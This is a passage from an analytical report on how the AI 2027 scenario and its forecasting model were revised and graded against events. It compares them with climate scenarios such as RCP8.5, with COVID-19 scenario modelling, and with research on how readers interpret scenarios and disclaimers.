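Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, gave several reasons for the earlier dates in their April forecast. METR had published a new version of its time-horizon measurements, and new AIs had continued the fast trend since 2024. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his from 5.5 to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6,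 an Anthropic model, had impressed him.

The post lists these reasons but, unlike the May 2025 revision, does not give the effect of each. We can estimate one of these effects. Going from a one-year to a three-year horizon takes about 1.6 doublings, or roughly six months if each doubling takes four months. So perhaps a third of Kokotajlo's shift of about a year and a half came from a new opinion about what is required, not from faster progress. The share would be smaller if later doublings are quicker.

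In August the team stopped relying on time horizons alone. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* added forecasts based on AI companies' revenue and on coding uplift, which is how much AI speeds up the companies' software engineers. In a simple version of the uplift forecast, Kokotajlo's middle estimates are that AI already doubles engineers' speed, that the gain (the speedup minus 1) doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to a speedup of 20. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. The full model also allows for AI speeding up its own development and gives an earlier date.

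| August 2026 forecast | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo's median is now only eight months after the story's date, the closest it has been since publication. Lifland still gives less than a 10% chance of an Automated Coder by March 2027. The story has regained some support with its text unchanged, but that support does not come from the April 2025 supplement. The August dates come from a different model, apply to an easier milestone, and are conditional on nothing slowing AI development. Anyone who cites the old supplement as evidence for 2027 is relying on a calculation its authors have abandoned, even if 2027 turns out to be right.

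### Edits with and without a date

The team marked many of its edits with dates in the text. The supplement's summary table shows the April and May 2025 medians side by side, and the December 2025 additions begin with "Edited" or a similar label. The team kept a mistaken argument in a footnote and added a note that it no longer accepts it. The AI Futures Project also published a list of Kokotajlo's median dates for AGI back to 2018 and Lifland's back to 2021, with sources for many of them.

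Other edits are harder to trace. The note on the story's front page is dated 22 November 2025, but its link to the team's "latest forecasts" leads to a forecast from 26 January 2026, so somebody must have changed the link without changing the date. The link still led there in September 2026, although the team had published two newer forecasts by then.

The post announcing the AI Futures Model changed too. Its summary now gives a delay of 3 to 5 years and does not note any change. A podcast listing for the same post, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (elifland, bhalstead and colleagues, 2025), keeps the original wording, "about 3 years". The 8 January correction may explain the difference, but its note mentions only a figure and the description below it. Copies of the post also differ on Kokotajlo's forecast. In one he keeps the model's median for the Automated Coder, and in another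 he moves it a year later, from 2029 to 2030. Both give this as his view on 30 December 2025.

The model's website handles this better by giving each forecast its own link, labelled with the forecaster's name and the date. Readers can display an older forecast beside a newer one. The links preserve what each person believed on a given day, including adjustments made by judgement. The front page, however, shows the current model. Visitors can still select the time-horizon method there, but it runs inside the August 2026 version, which has other changes, such as simulating the time needed to train each new AI.

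### Numbered releases and a retracted paper

Climate researchers number the releases of their scenario databases, such as versions 1.0 and 1.1 of the IPCC's collection of runs for its Sixth Assessment Report. Researchers can then name the version they used, and anyone who gets a different result can check whether the data changed. The research group Epoch AI keeps a dated changelog for its database of AI models. The entry for 2 May 2025 lists both a new column order and a new formula for the power used in training. Only the formula can change someone's results, so it would help to list such changes separately.

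Giving a revision a new version number doesn't alert people who are still using the old file, however, and a published scenario can also depend on someone else's work. The Network for Greening the Financial System, a group of central banks and financial supervisors, publishes numbered phases of climate scenarios that banks use to test how well they would cope with climate change. For Phase V, in November 2024, it adopted a damage function (a formula that turns warming into lost income) from a paper in *Nature* by Maximilian Kotz and colleagues. They had projected that by mid-century world income would be about 19% lower than without climate change.

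Other economists then found that the results depended heavily on faulty data for one country, Uzbekistan. When they left the country out, the projected loss in 2100 under high emissions fell from 62% to 23%. Kotz and colleagues retracted the paper in December 2025. Their corrected analysis put the mid-century loss at about 17%.

The retraction therefore matters much less to a bank whose test ends in 2050 than to a pension fund looking ahead to 2100. It also affects only some of the numbers in each scenario, because the damage function estimates how much warming reduces income, while carbon prices and the energy mix come mostly from separate models. To act on the retraction, users need to know which results depend on the paper, over what period, and what to use instead. The network can tell them this only if it has recorded which outputs depend on which sources.

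### What a version record needs

A useful record of changes has six parts, and the AI 2027 record includes most of them.

| Part | Why readers need it | In the AI 2027 record |
|---|---|---|
| Date | To know which version a quotation or critique refers to | Usually, though the May 2025 revision has two possible dates |
| What changed | To see whether the inputs, the code, the milestone or the conditions are different | Detailed for May 2025, with a link to the code |
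| Why | To separate new evidence from corrected mistakes and changed opinions | Given for every main update |
| Effect on the headline number | To know whether the change matters | By cause for May and December 2025, only as a total for April 2026, and missing for the error about cost and speed |
| Parts of the story now unsupported | To know what they can still rely on | Missing |
| Archived copy | To check the record itself | Dated links for forecasts since January 2026, but no marked original of the December 2025 post |

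Forecasters are most likely to leave out the parts of the story that have lost their support, because someone has to compare the model's new output with the plot line by line. It needn't take long. Using Lifland's inputs, an entry for the replacement of the model on 31 December 2025 could have read:

- **Superhuman coder in March 2027.** The chance is now below 9%, which is what the new model gives for arrival by August 2027. The old time-horizon-extension model gave 50% by that month.
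- **AI making software research 1.5 times as fast by early 2026.** The new model puts the speedup at about 1.1 at the start of the year.
- **Superintelligence soon after the superhuman coder.** The new model gives a 38% chance of a rise as fast as the median in the 2025 takeoff forecast.
- **The leading company's computing power.** The team now expects slower growth, so the story's later figures need checking.
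- **The theft of the AI, the leaked memo and the committee's vote.** No change, because neither model covered them.

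## Scoring the story and the model against events

Readers can tell whether the story or the model was any good only by comparing it with events, and each needs its own test. A record of revisions shows only what the team changed.

Suppose the couple finish their kitchen in week 11. The wiring was sound and the worktop came on time, but the fitter broke a wrist and the firm took weeks to find a replacement. In the couple's story, old wiring and a late worktop delayed the finish to week 12. A single story has no probabilities to score, so one can only compare its pace and content with events. Here the pace was about right and the content was wrong. The couple's six-week projection assumed that the fitting itself would take six weeks. It didn't, so the projection remains untested.

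The model's median was week 7, but it is fairer to score the model on the probability it gave to week 11, which was 6.5%. Someone who knew nothing about kitchens and gave every week from 5 to 17 the same chance would have scored slightly better, with 7.7%. Forecasters often use the logarithm of this probability as the score, because logarithms can be added up over many forecasts. But models of when superhuman AI will arrive predict a single event, so anyone who wants to score them before it happens has to use intermediate quantities that they also predict.

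### Wrong assumptions or wrong models

Epidemiologists had many more results to work with during the pandemic. From February 2021 to November 2022, the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub asked independent teams to project cases, hospital admissions and deaths three months to a year ahead. Each round had four scenarios, which usually combined two levels of each of two uncertain factors, such as high or low vaccine uptake and a more or less transmissible variant. Four to nine teams took part in each round, and the hub merged their projections into one ensemble.

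Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub*, point out that a scenario projection can miss because the scenario's assumptions don't match what happened, or because the model goes wrong even when they do. They tested these two sources of error separately.

For each assumption, the researchers checked whether the real value fell between the scenarios' two levels. If the scenarios had vaccine coverage reaching 70% or 80%, and it reached 76%, the scenarios "bracketed" it. The hub's 14 released rounds had 28 such pairs of levels. The researchers found data to check 19 of them, and 14 of those bracketed the real value.

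To score the models, the evaluation kept only the weeks and scenarios that resembled what happened. If a variant that a round hadn't anticipated passed half of national infections, the evaluation dropped the rest of that round's weeks. This happened in 7 of the 14 rounds, on average 22 weeks in, and removed 79 of 400 weeks. For the remaining weeks, the evaluation kept the scenario closest to the observed facts, or two if the data couldn't separate them. This left 31% of the combinations of scenario and week, and any large error in these comes mostly from the models.

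The models were overconfident. For weekly cases, the typical single model's 95% interval contained the real figure only 40% of the time, and the ensemble's interval contained it 79% of the time.

Coverage alone would reward very wide intervals, so the researchers also used a score that penalises width. For a 95% interval, the penalty is the interval's width plus 40 times the distance by which the real figure falls outside it. If a team projects 100 to 300 admissions and the real number is 320, the penalty is 200 + 40 × 20 = 1,000. A team that projected 50 to 350 would get a penalty of only 300. The full score averages these penalties over many intervals. The table gives the ensemble's score divided by each of two rivals' scores, so a figure below 1 means that the ensemble did better.

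| Ensemble compared with | Cases | Admissions | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model in which nothing changes | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| Forecasts made four weeks ahead | 1.48 | 1.41 | 2.04 |

The scenario projections did worse than the four-week forecasts, but this is not a serious failing, since the forecasts mostly used much fresher data. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the forecasts, because the researchers picked the realistic scenarios afterwards, and forecasters could not submit four versions of the future.

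Scoring the scenario assumptions separately from the projections helped locate particular failures. In the summer of 2021, the scenarios covered the Delta variant's actual transmissibility, but the projections missed the size and timing of its wave, so the error came largely from something else. Vaccine protection waned faster than expected, and people changed their behaviour. In the first Omicron wave, both the assumptions and the projections were good.

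If the method separated the two errors perfectly, the ensemble should have scored best on the realistic weeks. It did so in 24 of 42 comparisons. Howerton and colleagues infer from the other 18 that the ensemble was sometimes "right" for the wrong reasons. As a cleaner test, they suggest rerunning the models afterwards with the assumptions corrected to match what happened.

### How fast is reality, compared with the story?

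Nearly every claim in *AI 2027* has a date, which makes it easier to check than most scenarios. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) gave its numerical predictions a "pace of progress" multiplier. A multiplier of 1 means real progress matches the scenario's pace, and 0.5 means it is half as fast.

The simplest way to calculate such a multiplier is to divide the time the story took to reach some level by the time reality took. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the story came out in April 2025. In the story, AI companies reach $500 billion in June, two months later. OpenAI reached it in October, after six months, so the pace is 2 ÷ 6, or about 0.33. If the real figure hasn't reached that level yet, one can compare how far each has moved instead. In the story, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, rises from 72% to 85%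 by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%, a rise of 2.5 points instead of 13, so the pace is about 0.2.

Overall, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that events were moving at about 65% of the story's pace. In the story, AI goes from full automation of coding to superintelligence over the course of 2027, roughly 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, this would happen 32 to 51 months after publication, or late 2027 to mid-2029. They expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so they adjusted for this with their newer model and got mid-2028 to mid-2030.

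The 65% depends on how one groups the predictions. Averaging by category gave 58 to 66%, while averaging over individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. For example, if five predictions about computing power are all on pace, each scoring 1, while one about company valuations scores 0.3 and one about research speed scores 0.2, the average of the seven is about 0.79. The average of the three categories is only 0.5, because the five predictions about computing power count as one. To their credit, Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred categories, which gave the less flattering result. Someone who wanted to say that the story was nearly on schedule could have truthfully cited the 84%.

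The score also depends on which forecast is used for comparison. METR's coding time horizon, measured at 80% success, was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run among the April 2025 model's runs that match the story's speed. It was growing at 0.66 times the pace of the mistaken curve that the team had put on the story's website. The 1.04 doesn't show that the model was right, because the team had picked out the runs that fitted the story.

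The story's content is harder to grade than its pace. In the story, coding AIs in 2025 take instructions through workplace chat programs such as Slack and work more like employees than assistants. Lifland and Kokotajlo found little sign of heavy use through Slack but judged the prediction correct in spirit. That seems reasonable, but a critic could just as reasonably have marked it wrong. They published a spreadsheet of every numerical prediction and its outcome, so outsiders can redo the arithmetic more easily than the judgements.

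By July 2026, new data had raised the preliminary estimate to about 75%, and the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gave 70 to 90%, depending on which measures are included and how they are combined. But the team had also dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which had gone badly, and the computing predictions for late 2025. It had also split one estimate of how much AI speeds up software research into two, for public and internal AIs. Some of the rise from 65% may therefore come from these changes rather than faster progress. The team thought the story's early 2026 section, "Coding Automation", had held up very well. The events the story described for mid-2026, in which the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and makes acquiring computing power a priority, had mostly not happened.

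Outsiders checked the story as well. *Checking in on AI-2027*, written in the autumn of 2025, put reality about a month behind. The story was then about five months old, and events it had placed in month four were arriving in month five, which is a pace of 80%. At that pace, something due 21 months after publication arrives about five months late. A lag in months tends to sound small early on because it hasn't had time to grow, which is partly why one month sounds much better than a pace of 65%.

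A score also needs another forecast to compare it with, as the hub's had. Epoch AI published results from 421 people who had forecast AI progress for the end of 2025, half of whom expected AI to surpass human workers at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 88%, but the best score was 80.9%, so they overestimated progress, as the story did. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. The story was much closer on revenue, predicting $18 billion for OpenAI, which reached about $20 billion. The survey is only partly an outside check, because the AI Futures Project helped write the analysis.

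In February, the estimated speedup that AI gave software research was well behind the story's pace, mainly because the team had lowered its estimate of how much AI was already helping in early 2025. The whole plot of *AI 2027* depends on this speedup, and in November new evidence about it came from inside an AI company.

### METR's estimate

On 5 November 2026, METR published an estimate of how quickly Anthropic is improving its models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at the company for over eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its AI.

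METR concluded that Anthropic's models are probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The published measurement behind this estimate is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR also guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI is causing most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%.

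The last column below gives the speedup due to AI if AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, calculated simply as the speed raised to the power 0.8.

| METR's estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period | Part due to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Overall judgement | About 2 | 1.7 |
| Values that would not surprise METR | 1.3 to 3 | 1.2 to 2.4 |
| Benchmark index, with 95% interval | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) | 1.7 (1.4 to 2.3) |
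| Benchmark index, under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 | 1.1 to 2.3 |
| Benchmark index, with all developers' models | 1.4 | 1.3 |

METR offered two possible explanations for the lower figure for all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the later acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

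Readers can't check much of the rest because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and said it was protecting confidential information that could help other developers speed up. METR listed what it could and couldn't discuss, and warned that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. The redacted parts include METR's reasons for attributing the speedup mainly to AI, as Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the full version.

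Anthropic's public risk report in August described the speedup from AI as significant but short of a doubling. The confidential version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the real figure could plausibly be higher, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anyone who graded the story's speedup against Anthropic's public statement would have marked it lower than someone who used the private one.

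### Five months ahead of the story

Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took it to mean that AI is making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. They put this five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Their latest model, published less than three months earlier, had put the chance of a speedup that large by November 2026 at under 4%, even with Kokotajlo's inputs, which gave earlier dates than anyone else's.

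An event with a 4% chance happens about once in 25 tries, so a single surprise doesn't prove that the model was wrong. But it does shift the odds between rival models. If another forecaster had given the same event a 20% chance, its occurrence would multiply the odds in that forecaster's favour by about five. The size of the surprise also depends heavily on METR's central estimate. If the true speedup is nearer the 1.3 implied by all developers' models, the model did better than it seems.

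The surprise led the team to change its forecasts. It now focuses on the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI with no human researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had put the chance of an SAR before 2029 at 50%. The whole team now thinks one will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately and substantially slows AI development. The forecasters also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. They named METR's report as the biggest single reason for the change. They also warned that they had written quickly and might have made modelling errors, though probably none that would undermine the main conclusions.

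The team tried several methods.

| Method | Date for an SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AIs' research taste (skill at choosing what to try) | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI carries out | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speedup for each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
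| Tom Davidson's toy model, if AI can keep improving through better software alone | Some time in 2027 |
| The August model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The dates agree fairly well, but the methods share much of their evidence. Several depend on Anthropic's own data about one company, and the team concedes that staff may overstate how much AI helps them.

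In the last method, the team ran the model many times and discarded every run in which the speedup didn't match METR's estimate. With Kokotajlo's inputs, fewer than 400 runs in 10,000 would reach a speedup that large. The remaining runs have unusual combinations of inputs, and their median date is February 2027. When the team also required a speedup of 1.2 in May 2026, the median moved later, because the runs that met both conditions were accelerating more slowly. Even a run that matches both data points can do so for reasons unrelated to what is happening at Anthropic.

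Filtering can't repair a model whose structure is wrong. The team looked for the cause of the failure in both the inputs and the structure, and reached no strong conclusion. Howerton and colleagues suggested a cleaner test that would help. The team could rerun the August model with the more accurate figures it now has for computing power, staff and other inputs, changing nothing else. If the model then produces a speedup near 1.7, the inputs caused the failure. If not, the fault is in the equations or in the numbers that nobody can measure directly.

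### What others made of it

Cotra argues that doubling the pace of AI progress takes a larger speedup than it sounds. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more computing power for training. If AI speeds up only the algorithms, they have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Better algorithms need both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, tripling the pace of algorithmic progress with the same computing power takes nine times the labour (3²). Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra estimates that it takes roughly 10 times the labour, close to the 12-fold gain that Anthropic's staff informally report.

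The match is reassuring, but it is a weak check. Cotra rounds uncertain figures at each step and says substantially higher or lower values are plausible. Both numbers also come from the same company, and people are not good at judging how much faster a tool makes them.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that forecasts should move earlier but put the chance of an SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He worried that some people were now treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. He also asked why forecasters were so sensitive to the exact points on one graph when the companies had been describing a similar pace for months. That criticism applies to the team's method as much as to its conclusion, because a forecast that can move by a year or more after one report may move back after the next.

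The measurements may also become less reliable. Later in November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported for METR that the abilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure. One contributor, Nikola Jurkovic, co-wrote the timelines model published with *AI 2027*, so the people who measure progress and the people who forecast it overlap.

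### A closer story and an unsupportive model

On the speedup from AI, the story is now closer to events than the August 2026 model was. The model still didn't support the story, because in autumn 2026 the team's own calculations made the story's pace very unlikely. If the story turns out right, the reason will be the judgement behind it or luck. Events should match or outpace a scenario faster than 80% of the possible outcomes about one time in five.

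With Lifland's inputs, one of the April 2025 models had a median of August 2027 for the superhuman coder. If that AI arrives in 2027, the old model will seem more accurate than its replacement, but its calculation will still have been wrong because it contained the bug that overstated AI's help with research.

A lead on one measure does not carry over to the rest of the plot. The merger of China's AI projects, for example, has not happened yet.

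The new forecasts may never get a proper test, because they assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. In the same post, Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If companies do pause, a year without an SAR will not count against the forecast, just as the weeks after an unexpected variant did not count against the COVID models. If the pause has little effect, the forecast will be harder to score, and the team and its critics would need to agree before 2027 ends on how much slowing counts as substantial.

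## What readers infer from scenarios and disclaimers

Scoring a story and its model fairly requires remembering what each one claimed. Most readers don't do this, because they see the two together or see only the story and a headline about it. Authors try to guide readers with phrases such as "best guess" or with warnings like the one Shell prints beside its scenarios. Psychologists have tested some of the ways readers respond.

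### Detail and imagination

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983) reports a survey of 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of both that suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The second outcome is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more probable. Yet the geometric mean of the estimates was 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together, and 0.14% for the suspension alone.

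Each forecaster in Istanbul saw only one version, so none of them contradicted themselves. Perhaps those who saw the event alone couldn't think of a cause for it, and the invasion supplied one for the others. If so, the added detail may have corrected an estimate that was too low. The experiment shows that the two groups can't both have been right, but not which was closer.

Tversky and Kahneman's best-known problem, which has a similar structure, describes Linda, a politically active philosophy graduate. Of 142 students, 85% judged it more probable that she was a feminist bank teller than that she was a bank teller. Critics replied that people may take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist, or "probable" to mean "plausible". Chandrashekar and colleagues (2021) repeated a later study of this dispute with 1,032 participants. They found the effect for Linda, with no sign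 that ambiguous wording explained it, but not for a second character, James. The effect is therefore real but depends on the material, so a given scenario may not benefit from it.

Just imagining an event can also make people judge it more likely. John Carroll (1978) asked people to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the 1976 American presidential election. Those who imagined Carter winning rated a Carter win more likely than those who imagined Ford winning did. In a study by Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter (1982), some Arizona homeowners imagined themselves using cable television, while others only heard about its benefits. About 47% of the first group later subscribed, compared with about 20% of the second.

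How easily people can picture an event also affects how likely they think it is. Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (1985) told students about an invented disease. When the symptoms were easy to picture, such as headaches and tiredness, students who imagined having the disease thought they were more likely to catch it than students who only read about it. When the symptoms were vague, such as an inflamed liver, imagining the disease made it seem less likely. A scenario with months, memos and a committee vote is much easier to picture than a probability distribution, so readers probably judge it more likely for the same reason. But these experiments used short prompts about simple events, and none of them tested a story that takes an hour to read.

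### Scenarios as aids to decisions

Scenario planners claim that their stories improve judgement, but for a long time few people tested this. Phadnis (2017) found only three earlier experiments on whether scenario planning influences managers' judgement, all with students. Two tested whether scenarios change people's confidence and reached opposite conclusions. In the third, scenarios reduced framing bias (the tendency to choose differently when the same options are worded differently), and participants rated their own decisions as better.

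The experiment closest to this report's subject, described in *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (Gong, Lempert and colleagues, 2017), compared scenarios directly with forecasts. Participants recommended a strategy for managing a fishery under great uncertainty, using a computer tool that encouraged them to explore many options. One version of the tool presented scenarios and the other presented forecasts. The two groups explored the options in much the same way, but people with scenarios more often picked robust strategies, the kind RAND's planners look for. The main reason seems to be that they paid more attention to the worst futures.

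An invented example shows why that can be wise or costly. One fishing plan earns $10 million a year if the stock is healthy and $1 million if it isn't. A second earns $7 million or $5 million. If a forecast gives an 80% chance of a healthy stock, the first plan earns more on average, $8.2 million against $6.6 million. Someone who sees the two futures as scenarios may choose the second plan to avoid the $1 million outcome, but that plan earns more on average only if the chance of a healthy stock is below about 57%.

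Gong and colleagues measured what people chose, but not how likely they thought each future was. Participants given scenarios may have been cautious about a bad future they knew was improbable, or they may have overestimated its probability. RAND's planners want the first response, but an author who publishes a frightening story as a warning has to worry about causing the second.

### Words, numbers and warnings

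Authors can try to prevent misreading by stating how likely something is. The IPCC does this with a fixed vocabulary, in which "likely" means a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "very unlikely" at most 10%. David Budescu and colleagues (2009) gave 223 people sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report and asked what probability the writers meant. The participants' answers were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, so they underestimated the probability of likely outcomes and overestimated that of unlikely ones.

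*The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014), by Budescu and colleagues, then repeated the test with 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages. The same bias towards 50% appeared everywhere. When the researchers printed the numerical range beside the word, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)", the bias shrank and people distinguished better between the terms. This is good evidence that a number in the sentence helps. But a date such as "2027" has no such range attached, and readers still need to know whether it is a mode or a median.

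A disclaimer that a scenario is not a prediction may do little to reduce its effect on readers' beliefs. Melanie Green and Timothy Brock (2000) tested a similar label in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*. Participants read a story about a murder in a shopping mall, and some were told it was fact while others were told it was fiction. The more absorbed people were in the story, the more their beliefs matched it, and the label generally made no difference. A "fiction" label differs from a "not a forecast" label, though, because people know that a novelist may describe the world accurately.

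None of these experiments gave people a dated scenario with a model beside it and varied only the disclaimer. Such a test could be run cheaply by showing the disclaimer to half the participants and asking all of them to estimate the chance that the event happens by the story's date. Published scenarios provide cruder evidence, because nobody can observe how the same public would have read them with a different disclaimer.

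### How a worst case became "business as usual"

In 2011 climate researchers published four Representative Concentration Pathways (RCPs) for climate models to use, numbered by the radiative forcing each reaches in 2100. The highest was RCP8.5, in which the world's CO2 emissions roughly triple by 2100 and coal use grows fivefold. It was a baseline, meaning a run without climate policy, at about the 90th percentile of the baselines in the literature at the time, according to McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather's *Factcheck* (2026). That percentile describes a collection of published runs and, like the shares in the IPCC's later database, is not a probability.

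The meaning of RCP8.5 then shifted gradually. The modellers had assumed no climate policy, which other researchers called "business as usual". That phrase sounds like a description of present trends, and a reader could easily take their continuation to be the most likely future. The design of the set made this reading easier. The other three pathways limited emissions in some way, so RCP8.5 was the only one without climate policy, although the wider literature contained no-policy baselines with emissions as low as those in RCP4.5. Detlef van Vuuren, who has long led work on such scenarios, told McSweeney and colleagues that RCP8.5 had "never been a likely outcome". Hausfather, Peters and Forster (2026), in *On the death of RCP8.5*, partly blame poor communication between the energy modellers who build scenarios and the climate scientists who use them.

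Criticism of RCP8.5 began with its coal assumptions. In 2017 Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi questioned whether the world had enough recoverable coal for the scenario and called the return to coal it assumed "exceptionally unlikely". In January 2020 Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in *Nature* that researchers should stop presenting the worst case as the most likely outcome. They thought RCP8.5 was becoming less plausible every year as clean energy got cheaper and coal use levelled off.

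The climate scientist Michael Mann objected at once in *The STORY about the 'business as usual' story is misleading* (2020), contrasting Hausfather's figure of about 3°C of warming with the 3 to 5°C that people usually cited from IPCC projections. Other defenders pointed out that cumulative CO2 emissions still matched RCP8.5. This was weak support, because the pathways differ little in their early years and RCP8.5 stands apart mainly later in the century. Annual emissions followed RCP8.5 until the early 2010s, then flattened, and have since been closer to RCP4.5.

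A better defence was that RCP8.5 remained useful regardless of how likely it was. Some risks appear only at high levels of warming. Warming may also release more CO2 and methane from soils and permafrost, so emissions lower than RCP8.5's could still produce a similar forcing. These are good reasons to run the pathway, but not to call it business as usual. In *BAU wow wow*, Gavin Schmidt (2020) was happy to drop the term, as the IPCC had already suggested, but thought the change "just not very substantive".

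Readers who treat RCP8.5 as the expected future will mistake worst-case damage estimates for the cost of doing nothing. They will also overestimate how much warming climate policy has avoided. Hausfather and colleagues compare earlier scenarios with a preliminary version of a new one based on current policies, which reaches 2.8°C of warming in 2100. That is 1.7°C less than RCP8.5, but only about 0.7°C less than the average baseline, which reached about 3.5°C.

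### The scenario in an executive order

President Trump's executive order *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, published in the Federal Register in May 2025, lists RCP8.5 among cases in which agencies used science "in a highly misleading manner". As evidence, it cites agencies' use of the pathway to assess climate change in a "higher" warming scenario, which is the purpose its makers designed it for. The order adds, correctly, that scientists had warned against presenting RCP8.5 as a likely outcome, but it gives no example of an agency doing so. Even though Roger Pielke Jr. considers RCP8.5 implausibly extreme, he judged in *What is a "Worst Case" Climate Scenario?* that the order's description of the scenario fell short of the gold standard and perhaps even of a "bronze standard".

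The order also requires federal employees to be transparent about how likely their scenarios are and to mention the material assumptions behind a model's results. They should rely on "highly unlikely" scenarios only where the law requires it or the scenario is otherwise relevant to the agency's action. The rule about assumptions would help almost any reader. The rule about likelihood is harder to follow, because the people who build climate scenarios usually decline to give probabilities. Officials then have to come up with their own, as Stephen Schneider predicted in 2001.

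In *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7*, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) describe the scenarios that replace the older pathways for the next round of climate modelling. They consider it implausible that emissions will be as high as in SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5, because of the falling cost of renewables, the emergence of climate policy and recent trends. Their top scenario, High, has emissions "as high as plausible". They define plausible as having a non-negligible likelihood, and admit that deciding which scenarios qualify is subjective. They don't assign probabilities, but they expect people to consider the extreme scenarios less likely than the middle ones.

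| Scenario | Assumption about policy | Best estimate of warming |
|---|---|---|
| RCP8.5 (2011) | No climate policy | 4.3°C in 2081–2100 |
| SSP5-8.5 (2017) | No climate policy, growth powered by fossil fuels | 4.4°C in 2081–2100 |
| High (2026) | Governments roll back current policies | 3.3°C in 2100 |
| Medium (2026) | Policies stay as they were in 2025 | 2.9°C in 2100 |

Several design choices in the CMIP7 scenarios make it harder to mistake an extreme scenario for business as usual. The names describe emissions, from "Low-to-Negative" to "High", instead of watts per square metre. Hausfather (2026) points out in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* that the set no longer has a baseline without climate policy, so readers can't take one for business as usual. Readers who want a scenario in which current policies continue can use Medium. Most of the climate models will also calculate concentrations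 from emissions, so their results will include the extra CO2 that warming releases, and researchers will no longer need a more extreme pathway to represent it.

The change led to a new misreading within weeks. On 16 May 2026 Trump posted that the United Nations' "TOP Climate Committee" had admitted that its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!", and several newspapers repeated the claim. The IPCC neither made RCP8.5 nor retired it, as it explained in a statement. More importantly, RCP8.5's emissions are still projected to cause about 4.3°C of warming, but the claim that the world was probably heading there failed.

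Retiring the pathway also does not rule out very high temperatures. According to Hausfather, warming has a one-in-four chance of exceeding 4°C by 2150 under the final Medium scenario. Readers who took RCP8.5 for a forecast will probably see its withdrawal as good news about the climate or as proof of bad science, while those who understood it as a worst case will learn only that the worst case for emissions is now lower.

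### A delay made from two different numbers

Newspapers made a similar mistake about *AI 2027* in January 2026. The Guardian reported that Kokotajlo had "rolled back" his timeline from 2027 to the early 2030s. The article, which the Irish Examiner also carried, gave 2034 as the new date for superintelligence.

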